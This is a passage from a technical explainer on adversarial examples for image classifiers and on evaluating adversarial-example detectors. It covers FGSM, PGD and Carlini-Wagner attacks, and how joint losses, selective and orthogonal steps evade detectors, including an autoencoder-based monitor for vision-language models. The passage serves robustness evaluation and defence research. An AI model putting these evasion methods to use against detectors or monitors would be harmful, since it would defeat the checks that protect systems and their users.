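They call this label leaking. The formula for FGSM contains the true label y, so the change it makes carries information about y, and a network trained on many such changes can learn to use it. With the linear classifier of 3s and 7s, for example, FGSM subtracts one fixed pattern from every 3 and adds the same pattern to every 7. A network that detected whether the pattern had been added or subtracted could tell the digits apart without using their shapes.

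They define a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. They checked the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the error rate on adversarial examples was still well above the rate on clean ones.

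The effect vanished when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with the step towards the least likely label, which doesn't use the true label y. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on altered ones. The effect also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied and harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing robustness with FGSM and the true label, and suggest using the classifier's predicted label instead. This also suits an attacker who has intercepted someone else's image and doesn't know what it shows.

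If a classifier can learn to infer the true label from the pattern in FGSM images, a detector trained on such images can surely learn the easier task of detecting that pattern.

### Starting from a random point

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes another side effect of training on one-step attacks. Training equally rewards two ways of achieving a low loss on FGSM images. The network can become robust, so that no small change to an image raises the loss much. Or its loss can become sharply curved around each training image, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction and FGSM produces harmless changes.

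To get away from the curved region, Tramèr and colleagues take a small random step before computing the gradient:

x° = x + α·sign(z),  where z is random noise
x′ = x° + (ε − α)·sign(∇ₓ°ℓ(x°, y))

The attack stays within the budget ε and still computes only one gradient. They tested the idea on 10,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2, using the step towards the least likely label. The error rates were:

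| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random start, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two steps, no random start | 86.3% | 58.3% |

An evaluator who ran only the plain one-step attack would have concluded that training cut the error rate by more than half. Most of that gain disappears when the attack starts with a random step. On the specially trained network, a random step followed by one gradient step beat two gradient steps, so stepping along the gradient at the original image was worse than stepping in a random direction.

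*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that a random start helps prevent label leaking and misleading gradients during training, but weakens a one-step attack at test time. With α = ε/2, the random step and the gradient step agree on about half of the pixels, which move by ε, and cancel out on the rest, which don't change. If the loss were linear, this would halve the expected increase in loss. The random start therefore helps only when the gradient at the original image is misleading enough to outweigh this reduction. It may also make the image slightly harder to detect, since the change is about 29% smaller in L2 norm.

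Other versions draw the starting point differently. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) describes one that moves each value by a random amount between −ε and ε. Plain FGSM training is known for producing networks that resist only one-step attacks, and networks trained with this version still became suddenly vulnerable to iterative attacks at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The paper reports better results with more noise, typically up to 2ε, and without trimming the final change back to the budget. Training images can exceed the budget, but an attacker who exceeded it would be breaking the rules of the test.

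### What a cheap baseline is good for

FGSM is most useful as a check on other attacks. An iterative attack with the same budget should do at least as well as FGSM, because it can keep adjusting its direction. If it does worse, either it is badly set up or the gradients are misleading. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell evaluators in their guide to verify that iterative attacks beat one-step ones. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) goes further in its review of one defence, treating FGSM results as useful only for warning of such problems.

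In the original evaluation of Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples, the protected classifier was more accurate under a 100-step attack than under FGSM, a one-step attack, but people missed this warning sign. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists it among the evaluation's flaws. According to the paper's subtitle, fixing one line of code breaks Sabre.

FGSM can also rule out a bad detector quickly, and developers can repeat the test after every change to the design. The test can catch programming mistakes as well. Bryniarski and colleagues had to convert the Honeypot models from one software framework to another, and an AUC near 0.5 on FGSM images would have been a strong hint that the conversion had gone wrong.

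Using little compute also helps when researchers want to compare many models, budgets or settings. Abdelnabi and Fritz trained sets of up to eight classifiers, designed so that an adversarial example made for one would rarely fool another. For each of their many attacks, including FGSM, they had to test the images made on each classifier against all the others. Attacking eight classifiers with 10,000 images each takes 80,000 gradient computations with FGSM and 80 million with a 1,000-step attack.

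When an attacker creates an image using one model and submits it to another, FGSM isn't necessarily weaker than iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues took images that had fooled one copy of Inception v3 and tried them on a second, separately trained copy. The FGSM images fooled the second copy 56–58% of the time, compared with 41–46% for a basic iterative attack and 13–15% for an iterative attack aimed at the least likely label.

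Another reason to use FGSM is that older papers used it, so new results are easier to compare with theirs. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark for programs that spot faked images, includes FGSM and an iterative attack, citing compatibility with existing literature. It adds a third attack designed specifically to fool deepfake detectors, which is a sensible way to keep the old comparison without relying on it.

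### Claims that need more than one step

High accuracy under FGSM doesn't show that a classifier resists gradient attacks, and may not even show which of two classifiers is more robust. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, retrained an MNIST classifier whose developers had trained it on FGSM images, hoping to protect it against iterative attacks too. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, raised its accuracy under FGSM from 96.37% to 98.03% but reduced its accuracy under a 30-step attack with a random start from 54.75% to 1.23%.

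A high detection rate under FGSM doesn't show that a detector would catch other attacks, or that an attacker would need to make a large change to the input to evade it. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to attacks not designed for the defence as necessary but far from sufficient, and FGSM is among the weakest of those attacks.

Some evaluations still use FGSM as their main gradient-based test. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) asks AI agents to audit medical prediction models, including models that predict deaths in intensive care. Eniolade chose FGSM because it is practical, taking about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, and because it is the most widely used attack in the literature. A simple attack also suits this setup, because each agent has to write four attacks from a written description and report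 the results within 40 turns.

These are good reasons to use FGSM when testing whether an agent can carry out an audit, but weaker reasons to trust the audit's verdict on a model. Some of the models are logistic regressions, for which FGSM is the best possible L∞ attack if the agent's estimate of the gradient is accurate. But the models described as hardened were trained on FGSM perturbations, and the audit then tests them with FGSM. Eniolade acknowledges that iterative attacks are substantially stronger. Running even a 10-step attack on the hardened models would take little computation and would show whether they had learned to resist more than a single step.

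## Stronger attacks that ignore the detector

Like FGSM, the attack in Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge test ignores the detector, but it searches thoroughly instead of taking a single step. Most evaluations use one of two iterative algorithms, projected gradient descent (PGD) or the Carlini–Wagner attack, which produce quite different images.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD takes many small FGSM steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

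1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each value of the image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by a small step α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
3. Return any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and clip anything outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection, written Π.
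4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In one line, with xᵏ for the image after k steps:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α·sign(∇ₓℓ(xᵏ, y)))

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used ε = 8 and α = 2 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255. If a pixel's red value is 120 and the random start moves it to 125, a step with a positive gradient takes it to 127. A second such step would take it to 129, but the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step takes it to 126. With an L2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole change to length ε whenever it is longer than ε.

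Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much higher losses.

This is good evidence that PGD comes close to the highest classifier loss a gradient attack can reach. The restarts ended at peaks about as far apart as random points within the budget. An attacker therefore seems to have a choice of many different changes that fool the classifier about equally well, but standard PGD finds one of them without taking the detector into account.

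### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, did the reverse, fixing a wrong label t and looking for the smallest change that produces it. The L2 version of their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

where the first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the classifier towards t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The function f compares logits:

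f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

If an image has logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, and the target is "dog", then f is 4 − 2 = 2. It falls as the dog logit catches up with the cat logit, and reaches 0 when the two are equal. The setting κ controls how confident the classifier becomes in the wrong answer. If κ = 0, raising the dog logit further doesn't lower f, so the distance term keeps the image at the boundary between the classes. If κ = 10, f keeps falling until "dog" leads by 10, at which point the classifier assigns it about 22,000 times the probability of the next most likely label.

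The choice of logits over probabilities mattered a great deal. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on MNIST. One that compared logits succeeded on every image with a randomly chosen target, while the same formula with probabilities succeeded on only 44%. As an image moves from its original towards an adversarial example, the target's logit rises in nearly a straight line, but its probability stays almost flat and then rises sharply. For one of the poor versions, the gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times larger. A value of c large enough to get the search moving is then far too large near the boundary, where distance has almost no effect on the search.

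Even with logits, c needs tuning for each image. In one MNIST experiment, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the higher values changed the image more than necessary. The attack therefore uses binary search to approach the smallest c that works, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. When comparing versions of f, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps each, for a total of 200,000 steps per image, although 1,000 steps per round usually gave nearly the same result.

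The attack also ensures that its output is a valid image. It writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w. It then rounds the values to the whole numbers that image files store. The changes are so small that rounding can undo the attack. If it does, another search adjusts single pixels until the attack works again.

On CIFAR-10, the attack reached a random target label every time, with an average L2 distortion of 0.33. Even when allowed any step size, FGSM reached a random target label on 51% of images and the hardest target label on 1%. The attack was built to break defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and it also succeeded on every image against that defense. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as a stronger benchmark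 than FGSM that requires more computation.

### The same detectors under weak and strong attacks

In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner compared results on simple attacks with results on their own attacks. The simple attacks were mostly FGSM and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels by large amounts. Two of the ten detectors come from Li and Li. One applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the classifier's hidden layers, and the other blurs the image. Throughout the table, the attacker does not know about the detector. Figures in brackets are false positive rates, and a dash means the study gives no result.

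| Detector | Weak attack | Carlini–Wagner, MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (Grosse) | Near 100% | 98.5% | 70% (40%) |
| Separate network (Gong) | Near 100% | 98% | 70% (40%) |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen) | 99%, CIFAR-10 | – | 81% (28%) |
| Hidden-layer PCA, first stage (Li) | 80% (0%), ImageNet | 62% (37%) | 56% (40%) |
| Dropout (Feinman) | 96% (under 1%), MNIST | 75% | 95% |
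| Kernel density (Feinman) | – | Detects them | Fails |
| PCA on the image (Hendrycks) | – | Detects them | Fails |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (Grosse) | – | Misses a set of 100 | Misses a set of 10,000 |
| Blurring (Li) | Undoes FGSM | Undoes 80% | – |

The tenth, by Bhagoji and colleagues, is a classifier that takes only the first principal components of each image as input. It doesn't flag inputs as adversarial, so it has no detection rate to compare.

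Carlini and Wagner conclude that six of the ten detectors are much less effective than people had believed, even against an attacker who ignores them. Metzen's detector is the clearest case because both of its figures are for CIFAR-10. It catches 99% of simple attacks, but only 81% of stronger ones while wrongly flagging 28% of clean images. Some of that drop may be due to the reimplementation, since Carlini and Wagner found the detector very hard to train and report the best version they managed. Anyone who wanted to use the detector would face the same difficulty.

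Hidden-layer PCA looks even worse. It catches 56% of adversarial images, while a program that flagged 40% of all images at random would catch 40% of them. It is also only the first stage of a cascade that rejects an image if any stage flags it, so the errors accumulate. Five independent stages that each rejected 37% of clean images would together reject about 90%, and the real cascade rejected 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. But the 56% figure comes from ImageNet and an older attack, so the row does not isolate the effect of the attack.

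Feinman's kernel density detector relies on an adversarial example's activations being unusual for its new class. On CIFAR-10, however, 80% of the adversarial examples fitted their new class better than the original images had fitted the old one, so no threshold on the density score can work well.

Grosse's test compares whole sets of images using maximum mean discrepancy. In theory, this measure can detect any difference between two sets, but calculating it exactly is infeasible, so everyone uses an approximation. The approximation detected nothing unusual in 10,000 adversarial images made from the entire CIFAR-10 test set.

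Other rows show that a strong attack does not automatically get past a detector. Grosse's and Gong's detectors stayed near 98% on MNIST after training on examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack. They also caught targeted examples after training only on untargeted ones. The dropout detector, which switches off random parts of the network, caught 95% on CIFAR-10 and failed only against an attack designed for it.

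### The black border of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner used their own attack on MNIST and reproduced Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding about minor principal components. The early components looked the same for clean and adversarial images, but the late ones differed sharply.

The cause was that MNIST's makers had centred each digit on a larger black grid, so the pixels along the edge are almost always exactly 0. Principal component analysis orders directions by how much the training images vary along them, and the last ones here consist mostly of border pixels. The last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. A typical attack makes some border pixels slightly brighter than 0, which is a huge change relative to the natural variation in those components.

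The detector was in effect checking whether the border was black. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. They also point out that an attacker on MNIST might avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged.

Testing on a second dataset and checking which pixels were responsible revealed this problem. The stronger attack did not, because the detector also caught its images on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner advise against relying on MNIST alone, because they found that some detectors tested only on MNIST could not catch even FGSM on CIFAR-10.

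### High-confidence examples

With κ = 0, an adversarial example barely crosses the decision boundary. The target class scores only slightly higher than the runner-up, so a small disturbance can change the label back. This makes the example easier to catch for detectors that look for instability, such as those that blur the image or switch off parts of the network. It may also help detectors that look for activations lying between two classes.

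Raising κ removes these signs. If blurring shifts the gap between two logits by 3 points, it will change the classification of an image whose wrong label leads by 0.1, but not of one whose wrong label leads by 10. An evaluator who sets a detector's threshold using only examples with κ = 0 may end up with a detector that mostly identifies images near a boundary. Raising κ also requires the attacker to change the image more. Carlini and Wagner had to increase the distortion threefold to keep their examples adversarial after blurring.

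A simple attack that ignores a detector can expose a weakness that an attack designed to evade it misses, as happened with a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). LID uses the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data fill around it, and adversarial examples tend to score higher than clean images. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) reports that an attack designed to lower the LID score failed at least 95% of the time on each of three datasets. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that the detector misses high-confidence adversarial examples made without any knowledge of it.

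*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) reported that on CIFAR-10 the detector caught about 89% of Carlini–Wagner examples with κ = 0, but that detection tended to drop considerably as κ rose, especially at 20 and 30. The detector also caught only 42% of κ = 0 examples from EAD, a related attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes.

Training the detector on high-confidence examples did not solve the problem. Even when training and testing used the same attack and the same κ, the detector usually caught less than half of the examples on CIFAR-10. When it was trained on five values of κ at once, it caught less than 45% for every attack. A mismatch between training and test examples therefore can't fully explain the failure. High-confidence examples seem to be hard for this detector to tell from clean images, even after training on them.

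Feature squeezing, the best-known check that alters the input, has a similar history. According to *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), its developers reported 99.74% accuracy on a test set that was half clean images and half FGSM and JSMA examples. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), they reported that a simplified version scored 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against Carlini–Wagner attacks. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that raising κ for EAD, or ε for iterative FGSM, was enough to get past the joint detector on both datasets with changes that were still hard to see.

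### When the stronger attack is easier to catch

Researchers call an attack strong if it reliably fools the classifier with a small change, but a strong attack may be easier to detect than a weak one. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors on CIFAR-10 against attackers who ignored them, counting only images that fooled the classifier. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 for both attacks, feature squeezing caught 29% of images from FGSM and 8% from PGD, the stronger attack. But the LID detector caught 53% of FGSM images and 94% of PGD images, and a detector combining kernel density with dropout caught 35% and 92%. PGD was harder to catch for four detectors and easier for three, while the eighth caught fewer than 1% of either.

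The LID and kernel density detectors were trained on the same attack they were tested on, so PGD may leave a pattern that is easy to learn. That can't explain why NIC rose from 44% to 100%, because NIC trains only on clean images and checks whether activations in successive layers look normal. PGD keeps raising the loss long after the label has changed, which may push activations beyond the range that ordinary images produce. This also makes the model more confident in the wrong label, which would help PGD evade feature squeezing, because that label survives the squeezing.

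An evaluator who ran only PGD instead of FGSM would therefore have overestimated some of these detectors. It is safer to run several attacks at several settings and judge the detector by its worst result.

### Testing on an attack the detector has not seen

Cross-attack testing trains a detector on one attack and tests it on another, to see whether it has learned more than the first attack's patterns. One detector that Aldahdooh and colleagues tested uses statistics of how brightness varies in natural photographs, and was trained on PGD images. On CIFAR-10, it detected 99.9% of FGSM images at ε = 16/255. When PGD ran under L1 or L2 budgets instead of L∞, it detected only 5–14% of the adversarial images, at worst a smaller share than the 6.6% of clean images it wrongly flagged.

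*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) applies this kind of test to vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text. Its detector, SAEgis, adds a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the model's activations as 32,768 features, only 64 of which are active at once. SAEgis monitors the 256 features that respond most to adversarial images compared with clean ones, and flags a new image if unusually many of them are active. The threshold is meant to flag 2% of clean images.

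For the cross-attack test, the developers selected features using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested on two newer and stronger ones, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. These are the detection rates for M-Attack on one set of natural images:

| Detector | Built with M-Attack | Built with SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline using ordinary activations, one layer | 87% | 4% |
| SAEgis, one late layer | 95% | 35% |
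| SAEgis, three layers combined | 100% | 99% |

The late layer connects the image-processing part of the model to the language part. SAEgis caught 91% when it used only the image-processing part's first layer, which responds to fine texture. The developers suggest that different attacks disturb fine texture in similar ways but shift the image's overall meaning in different ways. Combining layers also raised the baseline's detection rate to 100%, so the gain is not specific to sparse autoencoders.

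However, SAEgis's developers had already used FOA-Attack, one of the two newer attacks, in preliminary experiments to decide which layers to combine and how many features to count. The other, M-Attack, is so similar that the two activate nearly the same features in the first layer. A test on an attack that played no part in the design would be more convincing.

All three attacks in the paper target the vision-language model alone and take no account of SAEgis, so the 99% is a zero-knowledge result even though the attacks are recent. Someone with access to the autoencoder could look for changes that mislead the model while keeping the activations of the 256 features low, and the experiments don't show how difficult that would be.

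## Attacks on classifier and detector together

An attacker with full access to both models can search for a single image that meets both conditions, C(x′) = t and s(x′) < τ. Gradient descent can't work on the conditions directly, because each is either true or false and a tiny change to the image usually alters neither. The attacker has to replace them with a quantity that falls steadily as the image gets closer to meeting both. Carlini and Wagner call choosing this quantity the most difficult step of a perfect-knowledge attack. One of the ten detectors they tested looked fairly robust under one choice but failed under another.

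### One function for both models

Gong's detector is a separate network with a single output, D(x), which is positive when the network judges an image adversarial. Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a function G, which acts like a classifier with one extra class, a, for "adversarial":

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each ordinary class i
G(x)ₐ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

Suppose the classifier's top logit is 5. If the detector flags the input with an output of 0.4, the adversarial class gets 1.4 × 5 = 7, the highest value, so G labels the input adversarial. If the detector passes the input with an output of −0.2, the adversarial class gets 0.8 × 5 = 4, so G keeps the classifier's label. Any image that G assigns to the target class therefore fools the classifier and evades the detector, and the attacker can run the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on G.

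The formula works only if the top logit is positive. If the top logit is −5 and the detector outputs 0.4, the adversarial class gets a logit of −7, so G accepts an image that the detector flags. An attacker can avoid this by adding the same constant to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose the logits are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", the target is "dog", and the detector's output is 0.4. The attack reduces the gap between the target and its strongest competitor. At first that competitor is the adversarial class, whose logit is 7, so the gap is 7 − 3 = 4. Once the detector's output has dropped to −0.2, the adversarial class's logit is 4 and "cat" becomes the strongest competitor. The attack then tries to raise "dog" above "cat", and would go back to lowering the detector's output if it rose too far again.

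G is mostly linear so that, as with logits in the original attack, one value of c can suit the whole search. The detector's probability would work less well in place of D(x) because its slope falls from 0.25 where D(x) = 0 to about 0.00005 where D(x) = 10. An attacker starting from an image the detector confidently flags would get almost no guidance from it.

The attack using G succeeded every time against Gong's detector on MNIST, and the average L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10 the increase was below 5%. An attack using G also defeated Metzen's detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers. This raised the distortion by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the images looked the same as the originals.

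Attackers don't need a combined function for some other defences. For example, blurring an image by averaging each 3 × 3 block of pixels is the same operation as adding a convolutional layer, so Carlini and Wagner attacked the blur and the classifier as a single network. This required no increase in distortion, whereas an attacker who ignored the blur had to triple it.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector checks for unusual weight on the minor principal components, so the attacker can change only the major ones. Bhagoji's classifier takes only the first K components as input, so attacking it shows how much more distortion this restriction requires. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions, with K from 9 to 784. The hardest to attack used 25 components, and fooling it took nearly three times the distortion needed for the version that used all 784. However, almost any ordinary convolutional network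 was harder to attack than that, even without a defense. Putting the same reduction in front of a convolutional network made it no more robust, which suggests that the earlier gain depended on starting with a weak fully connected network.

### A density term and a search in two phases

Feinman's kernel density detector compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer, h(x), with those of the training images that have the same label, Xₜ:

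KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²), summed over the images s in Xₜ

(The minus sign is missing from the formula as Carlini and Wagner print it.) The detector flags an image whose density is low. To evade the detector, the attacker adds a second loss term:

q(x′) = max(−log KDE(x′) − m, 0)
minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·(f(x′) + q(x′))

Here f is the usual term that pushes the classifier towards the target, and m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The logarithm keeps q on a manageable scale. For example, densities of 10⁻² and 10⁻²⁰ have negative logarithms of about 4.6 and 46. The new term reaches zero when the altered image is at least as typical of its new class as the median training image. This is a strict requirement, since a detector with its threshold at the median would flag about half of all clean images.

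Carlini and Wagner ran this search in two phases. They began with the ordinary attack, which usually produced an image that fooled the classifier but not the detector. They then added q and continued the search from that image. Splitting the search let them use one value of c to change the label and another to get past the detector. The attack worked on MNIST, but the average distortion rose to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice the changes. They didn't need the two-phase attack on CIFAR-10, because attackers who ignored the detector had already defeated it.

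Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, tried both a one-phase and a two-phase attack on their own detector. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, as training does, and flags an image if this gradient is unusually long or points in a different direction from those of the training images. Their one-phase attack minimises

f(x′) + N(x′) + max(1 − C(x_g, x′), 0)

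where N is the gradient's length and C is the cosine of its angle to the gradient of a chosen training image, x_g. The two-phase version starts from an image that already fools the classifier and lowers only the two detector terms, while keeping the label wrong.

On MNIST, the two-phase attack that started from a Carlini–Wagner image needed less distortion than the one-phase attack (4.13 against 6.17), but the detector caught its images slightly more easily (an AUC of 0.96 against 0.93). Across all five joint attacks, the AUC was between 0.87 and 0.96 on MNIST and between 0.50 and 0.59 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Dhaliwal and Shintre take the MNIST figures as evidence that detectors of this kind can resist a fully informed attacker. This evidence is weak because the one-phase attack gives every term in its sum a weight of 1, although the terms (a gap between logits, the length of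 a gradient and a cosine) have no common scale. There is little reason to expect equal weights to work best, so trying others would have been a natural next step.

### The attack on dropout

Feinman's other detector switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the predictions vary. If Fᵣ(x) is the list of probabilities from run r, the score over L runs is

U(x) = (1/L) Σᵣ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σᵣ Fᵣ(x)‖²

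The score is zero when all runs agree. If half the runs assign probability 1 to "cat" and the other half assign probability 1 to "dog", the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner used a threshold of 0.02.

They first tried the approach that had worked before, replacing D(x) with U(x) − τ in the function G. The detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to U's use of probabilities instead of logits. In the cat-and-dog example, every run gives its answer a probability close to 1, so a small change to the image barely changes the probabilities, and the gradient of U is too close to zero to guide the attack.

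They then dropped U from the attack altogether. They drew K random patterns of switched-off units and kept them fixed, which gave K ordinary networks with logits Z₁ to Z_K, and minimised the sum of the usual losses:

f₁(x′) + f₂(x′) + … + f_K(x′)

If all K networks give the target label, a network with a newly drawn pattern very probably does too, so the predictions agree and U is small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

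The attacker had the same knowledge and used the same algorithm in both attempts. Changing only the loss raised the success rate from at most 40% to 98%. Developers who had stopped after the first attempt could have reported, in good faith, that their detector caught most attacks by a fully informed attacker. The example also shows that the best loss can target the property the detector's score is meant to measure, in this case agreement between runs, without including the score itself.

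### How much distortion each detector adds

These attacks search for the smallest change to an input that fools both the classifier and the detector, and nearly all of them succeed. A detector's protection is therefore measured by how much extra distortion an attack needs.

| Detector | Images | L2 distortion, unprotected | L2 distortion, protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (Grosse) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
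| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Dropout (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Dropout (Feinman) | CIFAR-10 | – | 1.1 | About fivefold |
| Blurring (Li) | MNIST | 2.05 | No higher | None |
| First components only (Bhagoji) | MNIST | – | Below an ordinary network | None |
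| PCA on the image (Hendrycks) | MNIST | – | Evaded, no figure | – |
| Hidden-layer PCA (Li) | Both | – | Not attacked | – |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (Grosse) | Both | – | Not attacked | – |

The two detectors marked "not attacked" had already failed against attackers unaware of them, so Carlini and Wagner had little reason to build better attacks.

Carlini and Wagner call dropout's distortion of 3.68 on MNIST the largest that any of the defences required, although they report 3.81 for kernel density. They also report that dropout increased the distortion required on CIFAR-10 fivefold, to 1.1, but the increase is about six and a half times if measured against the unprotected network in the Metzen row. Dropout is the only one of the ten detectors that they consider not completely broken, and even the CIFAR-10 images that evaded it looked unaltered. Kernel density did slightly better than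 dropout on MNIST but gave no protection on CIFAR-10, so a detector's rank on one dataset is a poor guide to its rank on another.

These averages don't directly give success rates under a fixed budget. With an L2 budget of 3.0 on MNIST, the attacks on Grosse's and Gong's networks would probably succeed on most images, while many attacks on the density and dropout detectors would need a larger change than the budget allows.

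### Wasted perturbation

Many evaluations now fix the budget in advance and use PGD, which keeps the image within the budget by projection. The detector's condition has no such simple projection, so the usual answer is to add its suspicion score to the loss:

minimise ℓ(x′, t) + λ·s(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The result depends heavily on the weight λ. Suppose a search can reach three images within the budget, and the detector flags anything with a score above 0. Image A is the one the attacker needs:

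| Image | ℓ | s | Sum, λ = 0.1 | Sum, λ = 0.3 | Sum, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong label, passes | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.49 | **0.47** | 0.40 |
| B: right label, passes easily | 2.0 | −4.0 | 1.60 | 0.80 | **−2.00** |
| C: wrong label, flagged | 0.01 | 2.0 | **0.21** | 0.61 | 2.01 |

Bold marks the lowest sum in each column. With λ = 1, the search selects B, which scores far below the detector's threshold but leaves the label unchanged. With λ = 0.1, it selects C, which makes the classifier extremely confident in the wrong label, but the detector still catches it. The search selects A only when λ is between about 0.23 and 0.38.

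Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. The attack uses part of an image's perturbation budget to push one condition well past the point where it was met, while the other remains unmet. Searching over the weight λ can help, but the right range differs from image to image and the attacker doesn't know it beforehand. The weight also has to suit the gradients at both the start and end of the attack, and in the worst case no single value does.

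### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues removed λ by never adding the two losses together. In selective gradient descent, the attacker checks the label before each step. If the classifier doesn't yet give the target label, the step lowers ℓ(x′, t); otherwise, it lowers the suspicion score s(x′). No step is therefore used to make the classifier more confident once it gives the target label, and the relative lengths of the two gradients no longer matter. After the image fools both the classifier and the detector, the attack keeps lowering the suspicion score, which helps if the detector has a stricter threshold.

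The two kinds of step can still undo each other. If the gradient of the classifier's loss is a = (1, 0) and the gradient of the suspicion score is b = (−0.8, 0.6), the two point in largely opposite directions. A step of size α against a lowers the loss by α but raises the score by 0.8α. The next step, against b, lowers the score by α but raises the loss by 0.8α. After both steps, the loss and the score have each fallen by only 0.2α.

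Orthogonal gradient descent removes the part of each step that affects the other quantity. The attacker steps against

a − (a·b / b·b) b  if the classifier doesn't yet give the target label,
b − (a·b / a·a) a  if it does.

The subtracted part is the projection of the chosen gradient onto the other one. In the example, the directions become (0.36, 0.48) and (0, 0.6). Each step lowers the quantity it targets by 0.36α and leaves the other unchanged, so one step in each direction lowers both by 0.36α instead of 0.2α. These figures are exact only if the steps are short enough that the gradients don't change. If a and b point in exactly opposite directions, both formulas give zero, and no small step can lower one quantity without raising the other.

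Bryniarski and colleagues print the formula with the projection the wrong way round, and anyone who copied it would build a broken attack. Suppose the classifier's gradient is a = (1, 0) and the detector's is b = (1, 1). The projection of a on b is (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it from a leaves a step of (0.5, −0.5). The step's product with b is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so it doesn't change the detector's score, and its product with a is 0.5, so it still lowers the classifier's loss. The printed version instead subtracts the projection of b on a, which is (1, 0), and so leaves no step. They write that the step should be orthogonal to the gradient of the function not chosen, so the intended version is clear.

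### Four detectors from 2019 to 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues tried these attacks on four detectors that nobody had broken. One was the Honeypot detector, which plants weaknesses in the classifier and watches for their traces. The others were:

- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA), which trains a second classifier on the activations in the first one's dense layers.
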